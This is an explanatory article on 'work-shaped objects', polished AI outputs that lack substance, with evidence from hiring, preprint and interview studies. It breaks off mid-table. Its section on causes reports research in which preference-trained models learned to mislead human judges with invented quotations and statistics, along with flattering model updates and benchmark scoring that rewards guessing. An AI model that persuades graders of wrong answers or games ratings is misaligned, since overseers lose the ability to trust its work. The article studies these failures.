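# Work-shaped objects: AI outputs that look finished but lack the substance of the task

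## What a work-shaped object is

A work-shaped object is an output that looks like finished work but lacks the reasoning, checking or judgement the task required. It may be a report, program, slide deck, drawing or piece of advice. People could always produce such things, but they drew wide attention after 2022, when chatbots such as ChatGPT let anyone with a computer generate well-organised text in seconds. Since then, office workers, engineers and academics have complained of receiving documents that look complete but turn out to be of little use.

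Suppose a Danish company that makes office coffee machines is considering selling them in Poland. Its director asks a manager for a market-entry plan to help her decide whether to go ahead, how, and at what cost. The manager types two lines into a chatbot and forwards the result, a twenty-page document with a summary, a chart of the growing Polish market, a table of competitors and five recommendations. Its key figure is a forecast that Polish offices will spend €340 million a year on coffee machines by 2030, and its main recommendation is to work through a local distributor.

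The director cannot use it. There is no budget, so she does not know whether the company can afford the plan. The €340 million has no source, so she cannot find out who estimated it, or whether it covers the machines alone or the coffee as well. The twenty pages do not mention opening a sales office or buying a local firm, which are other ways to enter a foreign market, so she cannot tell whether a distributor is the best choice or only the first one that came up. She will have to do most of the work herself to reach a decision.

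*那些用AI“快速交差”的人，正在毁掉职场。* (roughly, "People who use AI to hand work in fast are ruining the workplace"), a 2026 column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a plan that closely matches the idea of a work-shaped object. The plan was more than twenty pages long. Its market data had no traceable source, it credited a competitor with a feature that did not exist, and it left out budget, schedule and staffing. At the meeting the next day, its sender called it a first draft and invited colleagues to fill in the details. The columnist names no company, so the scene is better treated as an illustration than as evidence of how common such plans are.

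### Reasoning, checking and judgement

The Polish plan lacks substance, meaning whatever a piece of work must contain or have been through before its user can rely on it for its purpose. Substance has three parts.

Reasoning is the steps that lead from the facts to the conclusion. Here it would include comparing the distributor with the sales office and the acquisition, and explaining why the other two were rejected. Without it, a report may still look defensible until somebody asks for an explanation, as Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) observe in *The Fabricated Front*, a study of 1,250 interviews about AI at work. Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, thinks the loss begins earlier, because writing is an essential part of thinking. A person who hands over the writing therefore hands over some of the thinking too, even when starting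 from detailed notes. Grunewald limits the claim to present and near-future models, and sees no harm in using AI to search, analyse data or comment on drafts.

Checking means comparing the claims in the work with something outside it, such as a statistical table, a price list, what a customer says or a test run of a program. The €340 million figure might be correct, but if neither the manager nor any software looked it up, the director has no more reason to trust it than she would have to trust a wrong one.

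Judgement means deciding what matters in a particular case when the facts do not settle it. A budget requires a good deal of it, because someone has to decide how many people to hire, how much the company can lose before it withdraws, and what it will postpone at home. In a 2024 passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog, the short-story writer Ted Chiang estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and that a hundred-word prompt supplies about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. Chiang was writing about art, but the same reasoning applies to twenty pages generated from a two-line prompt. With the company's accounts, the program might make many of those choices sensibly. In the example, though, the chatbot had no information about the company's cash, staff or appetite for risk, and its recommendations would suit almost any firm.

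Each part can be missing while the others are present. A plan might give a good source for every figure but never compare two routes into Poland. It might compare the routes carefully but rely on a market estimate that nobody verified. Or it might do both well and still recommend a three-year expansion to a company with six months of cash. The parts overlap, so some faults will fit under more than one heading. A budget, for example, needs verified prices as well as decisions.

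Because substance depends on purpose, the same twenty pages could be adequate as a sample layout for a business course. Substance also depends on how the work was done. Suppose two managers produce identical plans, but one traced every figure to its source and the other traced none. Only the second manager's plan is a work-shaped object, although no reader could tell the two apart from the page alone.

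Substance does not require a human to do the work by hand. *The unwritten and the unread*, a September 2026 essay by the law professor Matthew Sag, reports the view of another legal scholar, John McGinnis, that "unaided labor is a means, not the end." McGinnis would let scholars use AI extensively, provided they verify their material claims, acknowledge their intellectual debts, and understand and stand behind the judgements they publish. By the same standard, if an AI system had compared the routes into Poland, traced the market figure and priced the plan from the company's accounts, the result would have substance even if the manager had typed very little.

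### Errors, fabrications, drafts and slop

A plain error is a fault in one statement. If a careful plan converts złoty into euros at last year's rate, the director can correct the sum, and the comparison of routes is still valid. A work-shaped object can't be fixed this way, because she could correct every sentence and still have no budget. But the two often occur together. The columnist at Huxiu describes an operations worker who had a chatbot write weekly reports from raw data. One report included a supposed rise in user activity that came only from a change in how the company counted users. The supervisor spent an afternoon finding out whether to believe a report that had taken the worker ten minutes.

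Fabricated facts are a narrower category, covering citations, quotations or events that a model has made up. The usual word is "hallucination", though one complaint on Willison's weblog is that people have stretched it to cover any mistake, including a faithful summary of a web page that was itself wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, describes how Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, inserted invented material into transcripts of medical conversations. An invented source in the Polish plan would be strong evidence that nobody had checked it, but the plan cites nothing, so it contains no false citations to catch.

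An honest rough draft can lack as much as a work-shaped object. The manager might have sent one page of notes saying that the distributor looks cheapest, the other routes aren't priced yet, the market figure comes from a trade magazine and is probably too high, and someone needs to ask finance about cash. That page has no budget either, but the director can see what is missing and whom to ask. The twenty-page version hides its gaps by looking finished, and calling it a draft afterwards does not reveal them. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research people do with AI agents, describes the same problem in science as a widening gap between "looks like research" and "is research".

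AI slop is any low-quality AI-generated content, most of it made for the public internet. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the word "slop" to about 1400 and finds it on anonymous forums in the 2010s as an insult for lazy, homogenised films and other culture. In June 2025 the Cambridge Dictionary added the sense "content on the internet that is of very low quality", especially when AI has created it. One of Li and Banks's examples is a one-minute video, viewed 186.5 million times, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one.

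Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned AI slop and found that the most common marker was visible damage, such as merged bodies, distorted faces and a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". Their sample leaned towards images and video, so the finding may not hold for text. Still, it points to a difference between slop and work-shaped objects, the most troublesome of which have no visible damage. The receiver's situation also differs, because a viewer can scroll past the cat, while the director asked for the plan and needs it to make a decision.

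### Accurate text and human authors

A text can be accurate and still be a work-shaped object. In *I Don’t Want to Read What You Didn’t Write*, Colin Breck (2026) complains about AI-written summaries of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The summaries describe in detail what the programmer altered, split, merged or left alone, and every item may be accurate. But after reading them, Breck still doesn't know why the team is making the change, how risky or urgent it is, or where the programmer wants a reviewer's attention.

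The Huxiu column describes a product manager whose half-year review advised her to strengthen her "global thinking" and become more results-oriented in complex projects. She recognised every word but could not work out which project had gone badly or what to do differently. Her boss had given a chatbot a few keywords and passed on the result. The review didn't help her, even though a fact-checker would find nothing in it to correct.

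People can also produce work-shaped objects without AI. A consultant can reuse last year's plan with a new client's name, and a committee can commission a study to support a decision it has already made. Van Nuenen and colleagues cite 1981 research by Martha Feldman and James March on how organisations use information conspicuously to symbolise competent decision-making. Sag, who read some 60 to 80 submissions to two academic roundtables in a year, recalls that papers by people who had not read the literature used to be easier to spot, which implies that such papers existed before AI. Only one of the submissions struck Sag as pure AI slop. Many others showed what looked like signs of AI drafting, but Sag could not be sure how their authors had produced any of them.

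### Language models, preference training and agents

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on an enormous quantity of human writing to produce a likely continuation of a given text, one small piece at a time. Likely text is often true because people often write true things. *Authorship and ChatGPT*, a 2024 philosophy paper, contrasts ChatGPT with a snail whose trail happens to spell "I love you". A true sentence from ChatGPT isn't sheer luck like the snail's message, given what the model learned from. But its output still falls short of the standard of an expert's writing, because the human texts it learned from contain many falsehoods. The comparison fits a model that writes from its training alone better than one that can look things up.

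Preference training comes after that first stage. Human raters or other AI models score or compare a model's answers, and developers then adjust the model to make it more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Much of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use, such as the orderly layout of its answers and its readiness to follow instructions, comes from this stage.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a file system. An agent writing the Polish plan could search for official statistics, open the company's accounts, build a spreadsheet and revise the text to match it. A model without tools cannot do this checking. An agent may skip it, though, and the twenty pages might look the same whether or not it did.

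### Where the words come from

The earliest phrase of this kind is from the novelist Neil Gaiman (2023), who wrote on Twitter on 25 March 2023 that ChatGPT does not give you information: "It gives you information-shaped sentences." Five days later the technology analyst Benedict Evans made a similar remark, which appears in NISO's *The Information Community Wrestles with AI* (2023), a round-up from an American standards body for libraries and publishers. Evans said that ChatGPT tells you what answers to questions like yours "tend to look like", and added that with better models this might or might not converge on an actual answer. That reservation is useful because both remarks came early in the technology's life. Both are about answers to questions, rather than whole tasks or a colleague who has to act on the result.

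The term "workslop" drew attention to the colleague who receives the work. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), from Stanford's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp, introduced it in September 2025 in the Harvard Business Review article *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*. They used it for AI-generated work content that "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task". In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, they list well-formatted slides, long reports, non-experts' summaries of academic papers, and code, and they say the harm lies in transferring effort "from creator to receiver". MacLellan (2025), in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck*, describes a project manager who said she received such work from her supervisor, felt unable to ask for a better version, and did the job herself.

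The article rested partly on a survey of American desk workers. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* presents the company's own platform as part of the remedy, so its cost estimates call for more caution than the concept does. Walther (2026) was still using the word in December 2026, in *AI Workslop*. A related term appears in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026), which reports a complaint by Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, about unreviewed AI output that other people have to deal with.

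Workslop and work-shaped objects overlap but are not the same. Niederhoffer and colleagues use "workslop" only for AI-generated content, which excludes the consultant's recycled plan. They also define it as content that fails to move the task forward. A plan with an unverified figure that happens to be right could move the task forward, even though nobody checked it.

In January 2026 came an attempt to say what slop of all kinds has in common. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, propose three typical features:

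- Superficial competence: the output displays a skill that would take real expertise without AI, with little substance, craft or intent to communicate underneath.
- Asymmetric effort: an easy prompt replaces most of the labour that a person would have needed.
- Mass producibility: the content suits a digital system that generates and distributes material for a very large audience.

They offer these as a family resemblance, so an item need not have all three. The Polish plan has the first two but hardly has the third, because it was meant for one reader. This is roughly how workplace documents differ from the cat videos, although Kommers and colleagues count workslop as a variety of slop.

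Kommers and colleagues mainly defend slop as a subject worth studying. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply, and that critics have often scorned popular forms that later won respect. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and the paintings of Norman Rockwell as kitsch, and Rockwell now has a museum. The defence is persuasive for a picture of a friend walking on the moon, which succeeds if the friend enjoys it, but much weaker for a plan that has to support a decision. A harder case, which they also mention, is that of employees who use AI to produce deliverables they do not believe matter. If a report is filed unread, its form may be all that anyone required. In that case nothing is missing from it by the definition above, and the fault lies with whoever set the task.

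Will Manidis's essay *Tool Shaped Objects* (February 2026) uses a similar phrase to make a different point. A tool-shaped object, in Manidis's sense, gives its user the feeling of work without producing any. The examples include hand-forged Japanese plane blades, which take days to set up and cut beautiful shavings of no economic value, and FarmVille, a game in which a number goes up wherever the player clicks. Manidis mainly criticises elaborate agent systems, describing engineers whose agents write logs for other agents to analyse, in systems whose main output is their own existence. A tool-shaped object misleads its user, whereas a work-shaped object reaches someone else, who may have had no part in making it and has to decide whether to rely on it. Manidis grants that language models also do real work, and that the difference between a tool and a tool-shaped object is one of degree. It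 is not established who coined "work-shaped object", but the phrase follows the same pattern as Gaiman's and Manidis's.

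## Why a polished surface no longer shows that work was done

The director in the coffee-machine example had some reason to expect more from the Polish plan. Before chatbots, twenty orderly pages with a chart and a table of competitors would have taken somebody several days, and a person who spends several days on a market usually learns something about it. From the look of the plan alone, she could have guessed that its author had done some of the work. The main critique of work-shaped objects is that this guess is no longer safe. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

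1. People often receive work that they cannot fully check, so they judge it partly by its surface, such as its layout, length, grammar and tone.
2. This was reasonable while a good surface was hard to produce without also taking care over the content.
3. Generative AI lets people produce a good surface without taking that care.
4. A good surface is therefore weaker evidence of care than it used to be.

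Office work is especially exposed to this problem because non-experts find it hard to judge, as Barretto (2026) argues in *Most intellectual labour is proof of work*. Almost anyone can look round a house and see whether the builder took care, but it usually takes an expert to judge a contract bid or a technical specification. The managers who have to judge these documents are often not experts, so they go by how the documents look.

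In economics, the second premise goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence on signalling. An employer can learn about applicants' ability from a signal such as a degree or a well-written letter, even if the signal is useless in itself, provided that able people can produce it with less effort than others. Able people then find it worth the effort and most of the others do not. If producing the signal takes almost no effort for anyone, everyone can send it, and the employer can no longer use it to identify who is able.

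The business professor Ethan Mollick applied this reasoning to AI in early 2024 in *What can be done in 59 seconds*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing. Willison quoted it that February. Mollick wrote that readers take the number of words as a sign of effort, their quality as a sign of intelligence and the absence of errors as a sign of care. A middle manager's weekly report may matter less for its contents than as evidence that the manager has spoken to the right people and kept an eye on the project. To see how little effort such documents now needed, Mollick gave AI tools five tasks at once. In 59 seconds they produced a thirteen-page slide deck, a market research summary of almost 1,000 words, a course syllabus, a product launch strategy and some kitchen designs.

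AI writing can be good and still not show that anyone worked on it. Mollick (2024), in *AI's ability to write for us*, a book excerpt, gives the example of a professor's letter of recommendation. A good letter takes a long time to write, and the time is part of the point because it shows that the professor supports the student. Mollick expects an AI-written letter to be better than most letters professors write themselves. But once any professor can get one by pressing a button, the quality of a letter no longer shows how much its sender cares.

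The 2026 essay *Simulacrum of Knowledge Work*, from the blog One Happy Fellow, extends the argument to knowledge work in general. Random Chaos' *Goodhart's Law at Scale*, a machine-written summary of the essay, gives the examples of a market analysis in the style of a leading consultancy and thousands of lines of plausible code, which reviewers then check with more AI. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter who appears to be the essay's author made the claim more modestly, writing that judging knowledge work now takes more effort because "cheaper measures stopped correlating well with quality." That could be true even if the work has not got worse on average.

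### How much evidence a good surface provides

Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose that 60% of the reports a manager receives are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones look polished. Before AI, only 20% of the careless ones look polished, because their authors rarely bother. The probability that a polished report is careful is then

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 = 0.87.

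Now suppose that AI raises the share of careless reports that look polished from 20% to 85%, and that nothing else changes.

| Out of 100 reports | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and polished | 54 | 54 |
| Careless and polished | 8 | 34 |
| Careful and rough | 6 | 6 |
| Careless and rough | 32 | 6 |
| Probability that a polished report is careful | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Nobody in this example has become more careless, but a manager who relies on every polished report now relies on 34 careless ones instead of 8. The probability that a polished report is careful is now 0.61, barely above the 0.60 she would have assumed without opening it. Rejecting rough work has also become a worse policy, because the probability that a rough report is careful has risen from 0.16 before AI to 0.5 with it.

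How strongly polish indicates care depends on the ratio between the share of careful reports that look polished and the share of careless ones that do. If those shares are 90% and 20%, a careful report is four and a half times as likely to look polished as a careless one. If the share for careless reports rises to 85%, the two are almost equally likely to look polished. If careless reports were polished more often than careful ones, polish would count against a report.

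The example also assumes that the manager receives the same mix of reports as before. But AI makes careless reports quicker to write, so their authors may send more of them. If they send twice as many, she receives 80 careless reports alongside the 60 careful ones, and the probability that a polished one is careful falls to 0.44.

### Cover letters on a freelance website

Economists have tested the argument on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Employers there can receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so even a little information beyond the price is valuable to them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with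 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023 the site added a button that wrote proposals for some paying members, and employers could not see who had used it.

Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal fitted its job by having a language model answer nine questions about the proposal, including whether the writer seemed to have read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. Questions about fit counted twice as much as those about grammar, tone, skills and experience. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same freelancer got no points for fit. They measured effort as the time between a freelancer first opening the job post and sending the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

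In that earlier period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between proposals) improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, a substantial sum for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the equivalent price cut was $14.85.

Employers had good reason to give less weight to a proposal's text. Before ChatGPT, proposals that took longer to write scored higher, and freelancers with higher-scoring proposals, once hired, more often finished the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, the score no longer predicted a five-star finish, and among proposals written with the site's AI button, the ones that took longer scored lower. The time a freelancer spent still predicted a five-star finish, but employers could no longer judge it from the text.

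Galdin and Silbert found that the proposals' scores varied more after AI became available. Employers could still tell a well-fitted proposal from a generic one, but they could infer less about the applicant from the difference.

To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real market had not reached this extreme, since a better proposal was still worth $14.85.

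*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website with a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in keywords between a cover letter and the job post. It covered 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. After the AI button appeared, the correlation between tailoring and employer replies fell by 51.8%. It fell for letters written both with and without the button, so freelancers who still tailored their own letters got less credit for it. By contrast, the correlation between replies and a freelancer's reputation score on the site rose by 22%.

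Other experiments point the same way but suggest that the size of the loss depends on the setting. Bo Cowgill and colleagues, in work described by Columbia Business School, found that AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by only 4–9%. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most. Those applicants did not get more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Experienced readers may therefore lose less than the arithmetic suggests if they already ignore the parts that are easiest to polish.

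### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientific papers provide a second test, with expert readers. For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted to three archives from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that authors post online, often before a journal has accepted them. To identify those written with AI help, Kusumegi and colleagues compared the words in each abstract with the words typical of human abstracts from before 2023 and of GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts.

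They then measured the complexity of the writing with a readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. As a proxy for research quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference, where they used referees' scores to measure quality instead.

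This result is stronger than the argument predicts. If AI only made good prose easy to produce, complexity should have stopped indicating quality, but in these papers more complex prose went with lower quality. Perhaps the most complex prose came from authors who had left most of the writing to the model and had less to report. That would match the freelancers' AI-written proposals, which scored highest when the freelancers had spent the least time on them. But the comparison does not establish what caused the reversal.

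Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their method almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily. The papers it catches may so come disproportionately from people who edited little, which could exaggerate the contrast. Publication is a rough measure of quality, especially for a preprint posted only a few months before the data end. Complexity is only one part of polish, since a careful author may write plainly. The data predate current models, and Kusumegi and colleagues say newer ones could strengthen or reverse the pattern.

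They also found that authors who adopted AI went on to cite more books and more recent, less well-known work, so AI use wasn't bad for research in every respect. Signs of AI help don't by themselves show that a paper is thin.

### What workers protect and what they let AI hide

The employers and referees in these studies were receiving work, whereas Van Nuenen and colleagues looked at the people who send it. They build on the idea of effort opacity, which they credit to co-author Sahiba Chopra and which means that an output no longer shows how much human attention and effort went into it. In each of their 1,250 interviews, Anthropic's model Claude spent 10 to 15 minutes asking someone about using AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 from the sciences.

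Van Nuenen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, code each transcript for five things that colleagues normally infer from a person's work. Two concern authorship (whether the work sounds like its sender and whether the sender can answer for it), and three concern labour (how uncertain the sender was, how closely they paid attention, and how much effort they put in). When one of the five came up, the model recorded whether the person protected it, let AI obscure it, or did some of each.

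Workers protected authorship in 344 coded cases and obscured it in 464, while for labour the counts were 50 and 822. They therefore guarded authorship far more than effort, but still obscured it more often than they protected it. The exception was being able to answer for the work, which they protected more often than they obscured, by 1.39 to 1. Scientists were particularly strict about this, and one described checking every reference because experts would review the application.

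Some interviewees deliberately hid how much effort they had put in. A software developer finished a task in 16 minutes, did not tell the employer, and used the rest of the day to extend a weekend. Another worker edits AI-written reports and sometimes adds a grammatical error so that colleagues will know a human was involved. If people can add mistakes as easily as they can remove them, rough writing is not reliable evidence of human work either.

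Van Nuenen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to what other people can detect. A colleague may notice that an email does not sound like its sender, but no software can detect the hesitation that a finished memo leaves out. They also point to the habit of treating a delivered document as proof that the work was done. Requiring staff to disclose AI use would not change that habit, because readers would still not know which parts anyone had thought about.

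The coding counts someone as obscuring a cue even if they merely allow AI to hide it, so it groups a person who sends unedited text without thinking about it with the developer with the long weekend. The results therefore do not establish that most workers set out to deceive. The interviews are also self-reports by people recruited through crowdwork platforms, and Van Nuenen and colleagues did not observe anyone at work or question the coworkers who received the output.

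The machine coding seems accurate enough to support the broad contrast. Two people coded 50 of the transcripts and agreed with the model on 83% and 86% of the judgements about whether an issue was present. Their codes also showed workers protecting authorship more than labour. However, agreement was poor on whether the sender could answer for the work. This was the only item where protection came out ahead, so that result is less secure.

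### Objections to the argument

People produced empty work long before AI. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion who had spent ten years with corporate clients remembered plenty of junk and no golden age. This is consistent with the argument, since 20% of careless reports in the example above already looked polished before AI. Another commenter replied that people do turn out good-looking garbage, but "much more commonly they produce bad-looking garbage." Typos and muddled figures let a reader put many bad reports aside quickly, even though clean prose never proved that a report was good. In the example, the number of careless reports the reader can put aside this way falls from 32 to 6 with AI.

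The objection holds for some workplaces. A large consultancy with templates, copy-editors and designers may already have been polishing 85% of its careless reports before AI, in which case AI has changed little there. Polish could also be a weak signal before AI. On Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, the proposal score alone accounted for about 1% of the variation in whether a hired freelancer finished with five stars. That figure probably understates the connection, because it covers only people employers had already chosen, but it is not evidence that proposals were ever a precise guide.

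Polish is a weak filter, and this is a bigger problem now that readers have more to get through. The average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, though AI may not explain the whole rise. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that scientists who adopted AI then posted 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the archive.

Some people object that if the output is right, it does not matter how it was produced. They are largely correct when the receiver can test the output directly, as software maintainers can with a bug report. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the maintainers of a project who, a few months earlier, had known AI-written reports of security bugs mainly as slop that was easy to generate and slow to refute. Then the models improved, and the maintainers got better at directing them and filtering out bad results. The project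 fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month during 2025, and 423 in April 2026.

Most reports are harder to test than a bug fix. The director has to decide before she can find out whether Polish offices will spend €340 million on coffee machines in 2030. The closest she can get to knowing is evidence that somebody traced the figure to its source and questioned it.

The objection becomes stronger as models improve, because careless work is not always wrong. Suppose that 95% of careful reports are sound. With the AI-era figures in the table, if half of the careless reports are also sound, a polished report has a 0.78 probability of being sound. If 90% of the careless ones are sound, the probability is 0.93, and the lost signal hardly matters. The importance of the lost signal therefore depends heavily on how often unchecked AI output is right for the task. That rate may be high for a summary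 of a document the model has been given, but it will be much lower for an equally polished budget produced without access to the company's accounts.

A more radical objection is that some documents only ever served to prove effort, so nothing useful disappears when AI writes them. Barretto considers progress reports, contract bids and many other documents to be mainly "proof of work", a computing term for a calculation that someone performs to show that they have spent resources. A Hacker News commenter concluded that if nobody examined the quality of the content before, it was probably never very important. Horwath, in *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?*, describes a similar mood among people in technology, many of whom seem to have decided that knowledge work is mostly pointless.

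Barretto reaches the opposite conclusion, because organisations used these documents to measure their own progress and to decide whom to promote. Proof of effort is useful whenever the reader needs to know about the effort. Before ChatGPT, a better proposal was worth about $26 to employers on Freelancer.com, even though none of them wanted a proposal for its own sake.

The objection still has some truth. Mollick expects AI to help organisations burdened by meaningless paperwork. The old signal was also unfair to people who did careful work but wrote awkward English. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that AI raised the output of researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions by 43% to 89%, against 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the combined benefit to employers and freelancers fell by only 1%. Employers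 gained slightly because wages fell by 5%. Freelancers saved the time they had spent writing. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages on the real website, although they call this result preliminary.

The loss falls mainly on able people whom employers cannot recognise in any other way. In Galdin and Silbert's model, facts that an employer could see anyway, such as a freelancer's country and reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Cui and colleagues observed employers who stopped trusting proposals and turned to past work. That shift will tend to favour established freelancers over newcomers who may be just as good. According to Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job and offering the rest if it goes well. A newcomer can pass that test, but it takes the employer more time than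 glancing at a proposal used to.

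## How language models come to produce work that only looks finished

The chatbot left the budget out of the Polish plan and gave a market figure without a source, though nobody told it to do either. Such gaps have five main causes. Language models learn from finished documents, which show little of the work behind them. Developers then train the models to give answers that people approve of, and compare them on tests where a guess scores better than "I don't know". Agents also learn from automatic checks that cover only part of a task. Finally, a model usually has little information about the workplace it is writing for.

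### Learning from finished documents

A typical market-entry plan contains headings, a chart and a recommendation, but it rarely records the phone calls to distributors, the abandoned spreadsheet or the argument with the finance department that preceded it. A model trained to continue such plans therefore learns what a complete one looks like, but gets little information about how its authors arrived at the numbers.

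Form is easier for language models to learn than facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains this using spelling and birthdays. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training texts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so seeing a thousand of them doesn't help a model work out another. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

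A language model can learn the layout of a market-entry plan from patterns that recur across many documents, but it can't use those patterns to work out how much Polish offices spend on coffee machines. It can therefore produce a flawlessly formatted table of competitors and fill it with invented numbers. In one test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

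Models can supply some of the missing steps. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. An agent can also look up a figure. The 20% result comes from a model that had completed only the first stage of training, so it does not mean that a current agent with a search engine will invent a fifth of its facts.

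### Training on what convinces a rater

Preference training can reward bad answers when raters cannot tell a good answer from a convincing one. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A rater who spends a few minutes on the Polish plan is likely to notice the tidy layout before the missing comparison of routes.

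*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it used small, outdated models and later researchers found faults in it. It tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common form of preference training, on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

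For the questions, the researchers trained the model against a reward model, a second program that imitates human ratings. They tried one reward model built from ratings of arguments about such passages and another built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Then they hired people to judge 250 outputs per task from before the training and 250 from after it. The 35 people who judged answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each. The ten who judged programs were students of computing or electronics, and they had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

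| Task | Rise in share of outputs that judges approved | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the outputs more correct, but it made the model better at arguing for wrong answers. Before the training, these arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, they were consistent and included invented quotations and statistics that the judges believed.

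In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that paper's code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer, so the model could be right only by luck in those cases. The reward model did not see the passage at all and could judge an argument only by how it sounded.

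When Chandna and colleagues gave both of them the full passage and used a newer model that could take in that much text, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. But they repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judging. The switch of model also complicates the comparison, because even when they put the cuts back, training the newer model no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy, although accuracy stayed close to chance. For the programs, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect.

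The forum version of Chandna and colleagues' critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies also cut long texts in training, and that real raters do not have time to check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

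The result seems to depend on what the model and the grader can see. Training made the answers more accurate when both could see the passage, but without it, training could improve little except persuasiveness. A rater who compares two market plans without the company's accounts, or any source for the €340 million, is closer to the second situation. The experiment's faults therefore make it a poor guide to preference training in general, but a fair picture of what can go wrong when the grader can't check the answers.

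Independent evidence comes from the tests in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), where preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading statements that were literally true. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become excessively flattering. Flattery is a different fault from a missing budget, but both can get past a rater who judges an answer by the impression it makes.

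### Scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better policy however small *p* is.

Suppose two models take a 100-question exam. Each knows 60 of the answers and would have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. When they don't know an answer, one model admits it and the other always guesses.

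| | Admits ignorance | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 70 |
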